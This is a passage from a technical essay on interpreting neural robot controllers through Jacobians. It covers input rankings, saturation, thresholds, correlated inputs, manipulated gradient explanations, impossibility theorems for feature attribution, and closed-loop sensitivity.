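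Foot contacts scored low even though a walking robot needs to detect when its feet are on the ground. The trotting and bounding policies could largely do without the contact sensors because they also received a clock signal showing how far through the stride they were, and foot contact followed this clock closely. Yu and colleagues had left the clock out of the ranking. When they included it, it scored 28% for trotting and 38% for bounding, more than any kind of feedback. Its importance peaked twice per stride, around the moments when feet landed or left the ground. The ranking might be different on soft or muddy ground, where feet land less predictably.

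Yu and colleagues then trained new policies that received only the four leading kinds of feedback, plus the clock for trotting and bounding. These reached 94.7% of the original policies' performance for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding, averaged over five measures such as speed, body height and joint torque. Policies that received only the other five kinds reached just 11.7% of the original forward speed for trotting and 5.9% for bounding. The four leading kinds of feedback were also enough to learn two new gaits, pacing at 0.46 m/s and galloping at 1.57 m/s.

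This is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone, but the comparison changed the starting poses as well as the inputs. The original policies began training from random poses, whereas the new ones began from poses the researchers had selected for each skill. Better starting poses may have made up for some of the missing inputs.

For getting up, a policy given only the five low-ranked kinds of feedback could perform about as well as the original, although far fewer training attempts succeeded. Yu and colleagues found that the leading inputs were correlated with all the others to varying degrees, which is how the low-ranked ones could contain enough information for the task. The ranking therefore shows which inputs the trained policy used, but another policy could do the same task with different ones.

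### A robot arm that made little use of its camera

A low score can also reveal a fault. *Imitation Learning Inputting Image Feature to Each Layer of Neural Network* (Yamane, Sakaino and Tsuji, 2024) describes a robot arm that learned to pick up an object by copying recorded human demonstrations. Fifty times a second, the network received 24 joint measurements and 32 numbers summarising a camera image, and predicted the next joint measurements. Joints hardly move in a fiftieth of a second, so a network can predict accurately by repeating the current measurements and neglecting the image.

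Consistent with this, the arm often moved left even when the object was on the right. Over 55 attempts with the object in 11 places, it succeeded 29.1% of the time with one type of image network and 23.6% with another.

To measure the influence of each input, Yamane and colleagues multiplied its derivative by the input's rate of change:

Aᵢⱼ = |Jᵢⱼ · dxⱼ/dt|

By the chain rule, the signed products sum to the output's rate of change, so each one is an input's contribution to the current movement. The researchers averaged the absolute values over all time steps and attempts, then divided each row by its largest entry. The image features had very little influence on any output.

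This scale gives no credit to an input that stays constant, however much the arm relies on it. For example, the position of an object on a table determines where the arm should go, but it doesn't change until the arm picks the object up, so an input that encoded only this position would have a rate of change of zero until then. The arm's movement to the wrong side is therefore better evidence that the network neglected the image.

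Yamane and colleagues fed the image features into every layer of the network instead of only the first. In their derivation, the derivatives of successive layers multiply, so if each of six layers halves a change in the input, only 0.5⁶ = 1.6% of it reaches the output. If the same input enters every layer, the contributions add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5⁶, or 98%. The joint measurements still enter only at the first layer, so the output becomes more sensitive to the image relative to the joint measurements.

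In the redesigned network, the image features had a large influence, and the success rates rose to 80.0% and 94.5%. The better version succeeded in at least four out of five attempts at every position. The redesign also makes the image part of the network easier to train, because error signals reach it by shorter routes. The improvement may therefore come partly from better image features, not only from their greater influence.

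### Penalising the Jacobian during training

Xie and colleagues used the Jacobian to change a controller while it was still learning. They suspected that simulated characters made jittery movements because their policies were too sensitive to small changes in the state. To test this, they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + 10‖J‖²

L_task is the usual training objective, and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries. A penalty weight of 10 worked for every movement tried. The formula contains no input scales, so how strongly the penalty acts on each input depends partly on that input's units.

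With a standard network, the Jacobian penalty meant that training needed almost twice as many rounds, and each round took about 1.5 times as long. The linear policy network avoids most of this slowdown. It outputs a gain matrix without taking the robot's state as input, and that matrix is already the Jacobian, so the penalty needs hardly any extra computation.

The table shows the percentage of the control signal's energy above 10 Hz, a measure of jitter. The last two rows are for a more common method, which penalises changes in the action from one step to the next.

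| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no penalty | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Standard network, Jacobian penalty | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Linear policy network, Jacobian penalty | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Standard network, action-change penalty of 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Standard network, action-change penalty of 1 | 1.5% | Failed to learn | 0.5% |

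The results support the idea that sensitivity causes much of the jitter. The common method worked as well as the Jacobian penalty or better when its weight suited the movement, but the Jacobian penalty didn't need its weight tuned to each movement.

A version of the penalty that needs less computation, because it acts on one random combination of the Jacobian's rows at a time, did not reduce the jitter in walking. The full penalty restricts how the action depends on the state, but not how quickly the gain matrix changes over time. The matrix has to change fast during a backflip, which may be why the linear network did worse there.

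The linear controllers are easier to read in one respect, because the matrix in use at any moment applies to every state, whereas a ReLU network's Jacobian applies only within the current linear region. If the matrix's entry for lateral error is −0.2, it is −0.2 at any distance from the path. A linear controller can also have few matrices. The Spot robot's pacing gait repeats every 0.6 s and uses 15 matrices a second, so nine matrices describe the entire gait.

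Each matrix is still large, with about 1,900 entries, because the simulated humanoid has 28 joints and its state has roughly 68 numbers. Xie and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to find the combinations of inputs with the strongest effects, then ran the controller again with only those. The humanoid walked as well with 14 combinations as with all 28, and could still walk with two, though less smoothly. A backflip needed 20 and a cartwheel 22.

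For walking, a display could show 14 bars without leaving out anything the controller needs. But each bar would stand for a mixture of many joint angles and velocities, which is harder to name than a single sensor. Xie and colleagues say such policies can "potentially be more easily explained", but they did not test whether people understand them better.

### Masking irrelevant inputs

A robot that learns from demonstrations can come to rely on things its teacher ignored. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to move a green block to the centre of a wooden table. The person looks at the block, the target and the robot's hand, but the robot's cameras also record the table and everything else on it. The robot may then fail at the same task on a marble table.

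Parekh and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the teacher's Jacobian. They divide the robot's state into a relevant part μ, such as the position of the block, and an irrelevant part η, such as the colour of the table. If the teacher's action never depends on η, then

∂a/∂η = 0

The columns for η in the teacher's Jacobian are therefore zero, and the robot's should be too. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. If the table is the same colour in every demonstration, a policy can fit the training data perfectly no matter how it would respond to a different colour.

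Nobody can differentiate a human teacher's policy, so the Jacobian is a target here rather than a measurement. The method trains a mask together with the policy, using the same error signals and no labels for which inputs are relevant. In the simplest case, the mask is a fixed matrix M, and the policy receives z = Ms instead of the state s. The policy's Jacobian with respect to s is then (∂a/∂z)M, and any input whose column in M is zero has no effect on the action. The method depends on the state having separate entries for separate things, such as one group of numbers for each object in the scene. If a single number mixed the position of the block with the colour of the table, no mask could remove one and keep the other.

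In the experiments, the learned masks suppressed inputs known to be irrelevant, such as the background colour and the positions of other objects. The policies performed better in changed scenes than policies trained with competing methods. The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper's abstract gives an improvement of at least 30%, while its introduction gives a success rate about 9% higher.

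A normalised Jacobian display can reveal the same kind of fault in a finished controller, unless the display's scales come from training data in which the table's colour never varied.

### From a picture to an experiment

In most of these cases, researchers used the derivatives to form a hypothesis and then tested it with a further experiment. Hill and colleagues suspected that speed mattered and built it into the steering law. Yu and colleagues retrained their robot with fewer inputs, and Xie and colleagues removed the weaker parts of their matrices. Yamane and colleagues instead already suspected that the network made little use of the image, and used the derivatives to check. The 2022 gain-tuning study did not test its explanation of the network's advantage with a further experiment, so that explanation is the least certain of these findings.

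The experiments were necessary because the derivatives alone would have been misleading. One could not have predicted from the ranking by Hill and colleagues that the speed derivative would work in the steering law and the uncertainty derivative would make the robot unstable. Likewise, one could not have predicted from the low scores in the study by Yu and colleagues that a robot could learn to get up using only the low-ranked inputs.

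A ranking can reduce the number of experiments. The 2022 network took 24 hours to train. Retraining it without each of its 23 inputs in turn would take 23 days on the same computer, while testing only the two inputs that stood out would take two days.

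## Where a local derivative misleads about an action

A Jacobian entry is exact for a very small change in one input while the others stay fixed. People watching a display often want to know about a larger change, a change in several inputs at once, or the reason for the current action. The derivative can then mislead them even if the software computes it correctly.

### Saturation

Suppose a robot's brake command depends on the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

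b = sigmoid(10(1 − d))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so b ranges from no braking to full braking. The derivative of b with respect to distance is −10b(1 − b).

| Distance | Brake command | Derivative (per metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.007 | −0.07 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 m | 0.993 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 m | 0.9997 | −0.003 |

At 0.2 m the obstacle is the only reason for the braking, but its bar is more than 700 times shorter than at 1 m. The bar is also the same length at 1.5 m and 0.5 m, so its length doesn't show whether the robot has hardly begun to brake or is braking almost fully. In this example, the display can solve the problem by showing the action on a gauge and using the derivative from before the sigmoid, which is −10 at every distance.

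Saturation inside the network is harder to notice because the action may be well below its limit. Suppose the command is 0.8h + 0.05v, where h is the sigmoid above and v is the speed. At 2 m/s and 0.2 m from the obstacle, the command is 0.90, and 0.80 of that comes from the obstacle. With scales of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, the obstacle's share of the normalised Jacobian is 98% at a distance of 1 m but 5% at 0.2 m, where a viewer would conclude that the robot was braking because of its speed.

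The remedy that needs the least computation is to run the network once more with the obstacle at a harmless distance, such as 3 m. The command drops from 0.90 to 0.10, which shows how much of the braking the obstacle causes. The size of the drop depends on the reference input, so the display should state which input was used.

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) rejects gradients for explaining a drone controller because of saturation and sudden jumps. It instead uses a method that averages over subsets of the inputs, with a stationary drone 70 m from its goal and no obstacles in view as the reference. The paper supports its objection to gradients with a one-input example rather than measurements of how often the drone's network saturated.

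Replacing one input at a time can miss the influence of two inputs when either is enough to produce the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂). If i₁ and i₂ are obstacle detectors that both read 1, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Setting either detector to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Related sensors should therefore be replaced as a group.

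Researchers analysing recordings can leave out saturated moments. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured Jacobians of simulated robot-arm controllers and used only states where the action stayed below 0.8 on a normalised scale. At least a quarter of the states had to pass this test. A live display can't skip moments, but it can grey out its bars when the action reaches 0.8.

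### Thresholds not yet reached

An input with no influence now may gain a lot after a small further change. When the toy robot is 0.3 m from its path at 2 m/s, the speed entry is zero because the hidden unit h₂ is off. The unit would turn on if the robot drifted another 0.2 m to the left or slowed by 0.8 m/s. The empty speed bar on the display would then fill without warning.

The compressed-air controllers in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* have thresholds like this. When the researchers raised the forecast demand at constant pressure, the output rose smoothly with one compressor but in jumps with three, as the controller brought in more machines. If the output is flat between two jumps, the derivative with respect to the forecast is zero there, even though a slightly higher forecast would start a 30 kW compressor.

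The researchers also compared average gradients with SHAP, an attribution method that averages over subsets of the inputs. Both ranked pressure first, but the gradients put it much further ahead. With three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor above the first forecast, whereas the gradients reversed that order. Jumps that the derivatives missed may explain part of the difference, but the two methods also used different sets of random states. The researchers recommend gradients for ranking inputs over many states rather than for explaining single decisions in detail, but people would tend to use a live display to explain single decisions.

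For a ReLU network, the distance to a threshold is easy to calculate. If z is the negative number entering a unit that is off, and gⱼ is the derivative of z with respect to input j, the unit turns on when that input changes by −z/gⱼ, provided no other unit switches first. In the toy robot, z is −0.2 and the derivatives are 1 for lateral error and −0.25 for speed, which gives the 0.2 m and −0.8 m/s above.

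A large network has many thresholds, most of which hardly affect the action. It is often simpler to run the network with each input raised and lowered by its scale and mark the results beside the bars. With scales of 0.5 m and 1 m/s, the toy robot's results are:

| Change | Predicted by the derivative | Actual change in steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m further left | −0.10 rad | −0.34 rad |
| 0.5 m further right | +0.10 rad | +0.10 rad |
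| 1 m/s slower | 0 | −0.04 rad |
| 1 m/s faster | 0 | 0 |

This takes two runs per input. The marks would have warned the viewer about both hidden effects.

### Kinks and rough networks

A derivative can also change a lot while the action hardly changes. As the toy robot's lateral error crosses 0.5 m, the derivative of steering angle with respect to that error jumps from −0.2 to −1.0, but the steering angle itself changes smoothly. If the display multiplies each derivative by the input's current value, the bar for lateral error jumps from −0.10 to −0.50 rad.

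Shrikumar and colleagues show the same effect with a single ReLU that turns on when its input exceeds 10. Just above 10, the output is almost zero, but the derivative times the input is about 10. The network's constant term contributes −10, which offsets this, but a display of inputs would have no bar for that term.

In a rough network, the entries keep jumping. With the small ripple from the first section, the toy controller's entry for lateral error swings between −1.2 and 0.8 rad per metre over about 6 mm of movement, so its bar keeps changing colour while the steering looks steady. Measuring the response over a distance that matters in practice reduces this problem. A central difference with a step of 5 cm cuts the ripple's effect on the entry from 1 to at most 0.02 rad per metre. SmoothGrad, which averages the derivatives over many slightly noisy copies of the observation, also helps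 but usually takes more computation.

Averaging misleads when it mixes different situations. *Mind the Phase* (2026) measured the effective rank of walking controllers' Jacobians, which is roughly the number of independent input combinations that the actions respond to. This number was most informative when moments when the legs were mostly swinging were separated from those when they were mostly supporting the robot. The paper recommends recording both values alongside the overall one. A display that averages across a footstep would blur the same distinction.

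Some methods for cleaning up image saliency maps don't suit controllers. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back from the output. In the toy robot, the signals reaching both hidden units are negative, so every bar would be empty. Kim and Choi (2023) had a related problem in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*. They had to change some image-attribution rules for robot arms because joint angles and motor torques, unlike pixel values, can be negative.

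### Inputs that move together

A derivative describes what happens when one input changes and the others don't, which may be physically impossible. Suppose a robot measures its speed in m/s and the rotation rate of its wheels in rad/s. With wheels of 0.2 m radius, the wheel rate is five times the speed unless the wheels slip. If the brake command's derivatives are 0.30 for speed and −0.05 for wheel rate, an increase of 1 m/s raises the command by 0.30 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.05. Someone looking only at the speed bar would expect an effect six times as large.

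The remedy is to add the signed derivatives along the direction in which the inputs move together and show the result as one bar. The separate bars should remain available because they show what happens when the wheels slip or a sensor fails.

Combining inputs this way can hide too much when their connection is looser. In the earlier steering example, a one-standard-deviation increase in lateral error changed the steering by −0.05 rad, and the same increase in heading error changed it by −0.04 rad. The two errors had a correlation of −0.8, so when heading error is one standard deviation above average, lateral error tends to be 0.8 standard deviations below average. The expected change in steering is then −0.04 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0, and a correlation-adjusted bar for heading error would vanish even though the controller responds to it. It is better to combine only inputs with a fixed physical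 relationship.

Duplicated sensors are the extreme case. If two compasses always agree, training determines only the sum of their weights. Weights of −0.5 and −0.5 produce the same steering as −1 and 0, or 9 and −10. On the display, the first pair looks like shared influence, the second like one useless compass, and the third like two large opposing influences. Adding the signed entries gives −1 every time. But the third controller is worse than the others, because a disagreement of 0.01 rad between the compasses could turn the wheels by about 0.1 rad.

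An input can also have a large derivative because it corrects another input. Suppose a heading sensor drifts with temperature, and a second sensor measures the drift. A controller that subtracts the second reading from the first has equally large derivatives for both, although the drift is unrelated to where the robot should go. Statisticians call an input like the drift reading a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, SHAP and several other methods assign importance to suppressors. The derivative is correct here, since a fault in the drift sensor would affect the steering, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the robot navigates by temperature.

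Malili's study shows how correlated inputs shape a trained controller. The robot arms learned from human demonstrations in which the arm moved towards an object, so the arm's position gave away roughly where the object was. Some controllers trained with random errors in the object's measured position, and these learned to rely partly on the arm's position instead. Malili's formula for the remaining sensitivity to the measured position, relative to a controller trained without errors, is

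α = V / (V + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the measurement error and V is the variance of the error in the controller's own estimate from the arm's position. In a nut-assembly task with 12 mm of measurement error, one type of controller kept 23% of its sensitivity, which implies an estimate good to about 6.5 mm. A standard statistical model of the demonstrations had predicted 86%.

Malili then measured V at one error level and used it to predict the sensitivity in ten tests at other levels. The predictions were off by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.37 for the standard model. The derivatives were therefore far from arbitrary, but they were still misleading about robustness. In all 15 controllers that passed Malili's checks, a lasting error in the measured position moved the arm's aim by more than α suggested, because earlier wrong measurements had also affected the arm's position,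 and this effect builds up over time.

Derivatives of learned models can also fail to separate correlated quantities. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) differentiated a learned model of the environment, not a controller, to find which observations an agent's actions could influence. About half of the observations it selected were distractors that only varied along with the ones the agent could influence.

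### Changing the gradients without changing the outputs

A model's owner can also redistribute weights between duplicated inputs to hide what drives its decisions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds tax as a third input, which is always 40% of income, and then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model's score. The added term is always zero, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender's share of the gradient has fallen from 90% to less than 0.1%.

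Anders and colleagues prove that if a network has D inputs but the data vary in only d independent directions, another network exists with the same outputs on all the data and a gradient close to almost any chosen target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. Images have far more pixels than directions in which real pictures vary, so their gradients can be manipulated the most. Anders and colleagues altered image classifiers so that their gradient maps showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

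Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the saliency maps of three standard image networks by training them further, without hurting their accuracy. SmoothGrad offers little protection against such manipulation. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes classifiers trained so that their gradients highlighted the top left corner of every image. This training also made their SmoothGrad maps uninterpretable, although it targeted only the plain gradients.

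All these experiments used classifiers. A controller with a few distinct measurements has fewer directions in which its inputs never vary, but it often has some. The six rotation entries in the PX4 drone network describe only three angles, which leaves three such directions. Training barely constrains the derivatives in those directions, so they are largely arbitrary even if nobody has tried to make them misleading.

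Converting the six derivatives into derivatives with respect to angles removes the arbitrary part. Anders and colleagues propose a similar correction for any network. They estimate the directions in which real data vary near the current input, for example from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and keep only the gradient's components along those directions. The result depends on the inputs' units, so the inputs should first be put on a common scale. After the correction, the maps of the original and altered classifiers looked much alike. The correction took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of colour images, but a controller with 15 inputs would need far less computation.

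### Inputs that matter only in combination

Two inputs can have a joint effect that neither has alone. When the toy robot is 0.3 m from the path and moving at 2 m/s, its steering changes by −0.03 rad if lateral error grows by 0.15 m, and not at all if the robot slows by 0.5 m/s. If both happen, h₂ turns on and the steering changes by −0.09 rad. Neither the derivatives nor tests that change one input at a time would reveal the extra −0.06 rad.

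The mixed difference measures this extra effect:

f(both changed) − f(first changed) − f(second changed) + f(neither changed)

Second derivatives cannot detect interactions between inputs within a linear region of a ReLU network, because they are zero there. A display can test for interactions by changing two inputs together, but 15 inputs form 105 pairs, so testing every pair takes 105 runs on top of those for single inputs. The display can instead test only a few pairs that an engineer expects to interact, such as speed and distance to an obstacle.

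A derivative can also mislead when a controller takes the minimum of several inputs, which is common. Suppose a nearby obstacle limits a robot to 3.0 m/s, a bend limits it to 3.1 m/s, and the controller uses the lower limit. If the obstacle moved away, the bend would still prevent the robot from speeding up by more than 0.1 m/s. Yet the derivative is 1 for the obstacle's limit and 0 for the bend's, which makes the bend look irrelevant. Raising the limits by 0.5 m/s in a test run, separately and together, shows the bend's effect, because the speed rises by 0.1 m/s when only the obstacle's limit is raised and by 0.5 m/s when both are.

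### The impossibility theorem

Replacing derivatives with a more sophisticated attribution method would not necessarily improve the display. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, can be worse than derivatives at showing how a model responds near the current input.

The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's current output and its average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, it scores each input as if that input's function were the whole model.

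The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The possible models must include ones that combine any given behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose someone uses such a score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the current input, such as whether its output rises or falls when the input increases. In the worst case, the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

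Suppose there is one input, x, currently at 1, with a baseline of 0. Let f₁(x) = x, and let f₂(x) be 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current input, so any complete attribution method gives x a score of 1 for both. But their derivatives at the current input are 1 and −1, so a small increase in x raises f₁ and lowers f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any score and any two local behaviours.

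The theorem is about the worst case, but the score can also be unreliable on average for simple models. For functions of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. The shares on a display add up to 100% rather than to a change in the action. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably distinguishes models that respond to an input from models that hardly do, provided the change is small enough. How small depends on the network. For the toy robot at 2 m/s, the entry for lateral error is exact for a leftward drift of up to 20 cm when the robot is 0.3 m from the path, but only up to 1 cm when it is 0.49 m away.

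Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results when they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients sometimes did much better on tables of named measurements, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The researchers suspect that the networks for tables were simpler. A small controller with named inputs is more like those networks than like an image classifier, but its gradients still need checking, because gradients failed on some tables too.

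*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for scores of individual inputs, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. Scores for whole groups avoid the problem, which is another reason to give closely linked sensors one shared bar.

Despite these two results, running a network on changed inputs still shows directly how it responds. Twenty-one runs spaced 5 cm apart cover half a metre on either side of the robot. If the steering angle never changes by more than 1 rad per metre of lateral error, the angle anywhere between two of these points is within 0.025 rad of the angle at the nearer one. At the speed Hegre and colleagues measured for their drone network, 21 runs would take about 2 ms.

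Computing time rises steeply when several inputs change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. If changing ten inputs by 5% could move the output by more than 1%, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect this sensitivity more than 90% of the time. At the same 93.4 µs per run, that would take almost two seconds.

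## From one action to behaviour over time

A Jacobian entry describes how an input affects the next command, but people usually care about where the robot ends up. In a closed loop, the controller also responds to the results of its own commands, and these later responses can cancel an input's effect or let it build up.

Suppose the toy robot is on a straight path and its heading sensor starts to read 0.02 rad too far to the left. The steering changes by −0.02 rad, as the Jacobian entry of −1.0 predicts. The robot then drifts to the right until its lateral error offsets the false reading, which happens when −0.2y − 0.02 = 0, or y = −0.1 m. From then on it drives parallel to the path with its wheels straight, 10 cm off course. The Jacobian entry would also be −1.0 if the error lasted only a single time step, but the robot would then soon return to the path.

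### One step around the loop

Let x now stand for the state of the robot, u for its action and x′ = f(x, u) for its state one step later. Near the current state, three matrices describe how small changes spread. A is the derivative of f with respect to the state, B is its derivative with respect to the action, and C is the derivative of the observation with respect to the state. A small deviation dx changes the observation by C dx, which changes the action by JC dx. The next state therefore changes by

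dx′ = (A + BJC) dx

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, compute this matrix for small neural controllers that observe the whole state, so that C drops out. If Mₜ is the matrix at step t, the deviation after T steps is

dx_T = M_T₋₁ … M₁M₀ dx₀

A sensor error n at step t first changes the state by BₜJₜn, and the later matrices carry that change forward:

effect at step T = M_T₋₁ … Mₜ₊₁BₜJₜn

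If the controller has one action, all its inputs act on the robot through the same column B. Ranking one-step input errors by their effect on the robot then gives the same order as ranking the Jacobian entries, if both use the same scales. The order can change when some errors last longer than others, or when the controller has several actions.

A system with one state shows how much duration matters:

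x′ = 1.2x + 0.1u

u = −4x + 4n

The sensor reads x − n instead of x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x′ = 0.8x + 0.4n, so the loop multiplies any deviation by 0.8 at each step.

| Steps after the error begins | x if the error lasts one step | x if the error stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40n | 0.40n |
| 2 | 0.32n | 0.72n |
| 5 | 0.16n | 1.34n |
| 10 | 0.05n | 1.79n |
| Eventually | 0 | 2n |

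The Jacobian entry for n is 4 throughout, but the lasting change in the action has the opposite sign. The action jumps to 4n at first, but once x has settled at 2n, the action is −8n + 4n = −4n. This system moves away from zero if left alone, so holding it at 2n takes a steady push toward zero.

An input with a smaller entry can also have the larger effect. If a second input has an entry of 1, a constant error m in it moves x by 0.1m/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5m. An error n in the first input that flips sign at every step moves x by only 0.22n, although that input's entry is four times as large.

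Without feedback, the factor would be 1.2 instead of 0.8, so over ten steps a deviation would grow about sixfold instead of shrinking to about a tenth. *The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2023) shows that for an unstable system, the gradient without feedback can be larger than the gradient with feedback by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. It also proves that if the feedback stabilises the linearised system, the error of the linear approximation does not grow exponentially. This helps a display as long as its calculation includes the controller's corrections.

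With several states, checking each matrix separately is not enough to tell whether deviations will shrink over time. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and its transpose both have two eigenvalues of 0.5, so applying either one repeatedly eventually shrinks any deviation. But alternating between them, as a walking robot might when it switches feet, can amplify a deviation about 4.5 times every two steps.

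### Variables that good control holds steady

Scaling by the standard deviation gives short bars to variables that the controller regulates well. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an extreme case. A controller holds a variable P at zero against a slowly varying disturbance D that it cannot measure. Its output O changes at a rate of −100P, and P = O + D. The standard deviation of D is 1, while that of P is only 0.043.

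P is the controller's only input, yet its correlation with the output was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, D, was −0.999. An engineer who searched the logs for correlations would conclude that the controller responds to D and ignores P.

Derivatives avoid this mistake, but scaling them by the standard deviation brings some of it back. Suppose the controller had a second input with a standard deviation of 1 and a tenth of P's derivative. P's share would be 0.043/(0.043 + 0.1) = 30%. Without control, P would vary as much as the disturbance, and scaling by that variation would raise its share to 91%. For a regulated variable, the largest allowed deviation is therefore a better scale than the standard deviation.

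Another option is to deliberately vary an input that good control would keep steady. The compressed-air study, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, varied the pressure in a wave while holding demand constant. The pressure's SHAP scores rose mainly while the pressure was rising or falling. At the lowest allowed pressure, the scores showed a strong push towards more compressor power. An observer might never see this in a plant that keeps its pressure near the target.

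Scores can also have the opposite bias, towards inputs that move a lot. Yu and colleagues found that the rear hip joints, which swing through a wide range during trotting, scored higher than most other joints. They attribute this to the power the rear legs deliver. But their method multiplies the averaged derivative by the input's distance from zero, so a joint that swings further can score higher even if the controller is no more sensitive to it.

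### Previous actions as inputs

Many controllers receive their own previous action as an input. For the four-legged robot that Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained in *DiffContact*, the previous action makes up 12 of the observation's 60 numbers, one for each joint. A display can attribute the influence of older observations to these inputs.

Consider a controller that smooths its commands with aₜ = 0.8aₜ₋₁ − 0.2oₜ, where o is its only sensor reading. If both inputs have the same scale, the previous action gets a share of 80%. But the previous action was itself a response to earlier readings. Substituting the rule into itself gives

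aₜ = −0.2(oₜ + 0.8oₜ₋₁ + 0.64oₜ₋₂ + …)

Apart from the effect of the initial action, which fades, the action depends entirely on the sensor readings. A lasting change of 1 in the reading eventually changes the action by −0.2/(1 − 0.8) = −1. With a recurrent controller, the display similarly attributes the effect of earlier readings to the hidden state.

Sometimes, though, the large share is a real warning. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. In a recording of a wait at a red light, a network that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the one when the light turns green, but on the road it would never start.

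Wen and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on six simulated movement tasks, then tested how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. The prediction error was 3 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert in HalfCheetah, and 38 times smaller in Humanoid. The imitators whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the lowest rewards, and some imitators in HalfCheetah never started to move.

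These networks did not receive the previous action directly, but they could infer it from the last two observations, which they received as input. A display would therefore have had no bar marked "previous action", and the copying would have looked like a response to the sensors.

More training data doesn't always help. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a network learns to correct another controller's action. Its training target is the human operator's action minus the controller's action, and the controller's action is also one of its inputs. However many examples it sees, the network can get the controller's part of the target exactly from that input.

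The total response to a lasting change helps distinguish smoothing from copying. A copycat with aₜ = 0.99aₜ₋₁ − 0.001oₜ has a total response of only −0.1 and takes 230 steps to reach 90% of it, while the smoothing controller reaches 90% of its total of −1 in 11 steps. A display can calculate the total by following the derivatives through the previous action, and show it next to the ordinary bar.

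### Estimators between the sensors and the network

A bar marked "velocity" may not correspond to any sensor. Yu and colleagues describe how a real robot would obtain the inputs they studied in simulation. Motor encoders measure joint positions, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, supplies the direction of gravity and the angular velocity. But an estimator calculates the body's linear velocity from the leg movements and the measured acceleration.

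The four kinds of feedback that made up about 80% of the importance in the study would therefore come from only two kinds of sensor, encoders and the IMU. The encoders would also supply the joint velocities and foot positions, which ranked low. A single faulty encoder could disturb four of the nine bars.

To find the influence of a physical sensor, the display has to continue the chain rule through the estimator. Suppose an estimator updates the velocity every 10 ms:

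new estimate = 0.9(old estimate + 0.01 × acceleration) + 0.1 × leg speed

If the feet slip and the leg speed reads 0.1 m/s too high for a while, the velocity estimate also becomes 0.1 m/s too high. A constant accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² shifts the estimate by only 0.009 m/s. But a jolt of 20 m/s² that lasts one update changes the estimate by 0.18 m/s at once, and the leg speed would have to jump by 1.8 m/s to have the same effect. Which sensor matters most therefore depends on how long the change lasts, although the network's derivative with respect to velocity is the same in each case.

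Yu and colleagues suggest refining the importance ranking with each sensor's noise level. If an important input is unreliable, they suggest training another network to estimate it from more reliable sensors. That may improve the robot, but it adds another layer between the display and the hardware.

### What a trajectory display would need

A display of trajectory-level sensitivity needs the matrices A and B. The controller's weights don't contain these matrices, so they have to come from equations of motion, a simulator or a model learned from data.

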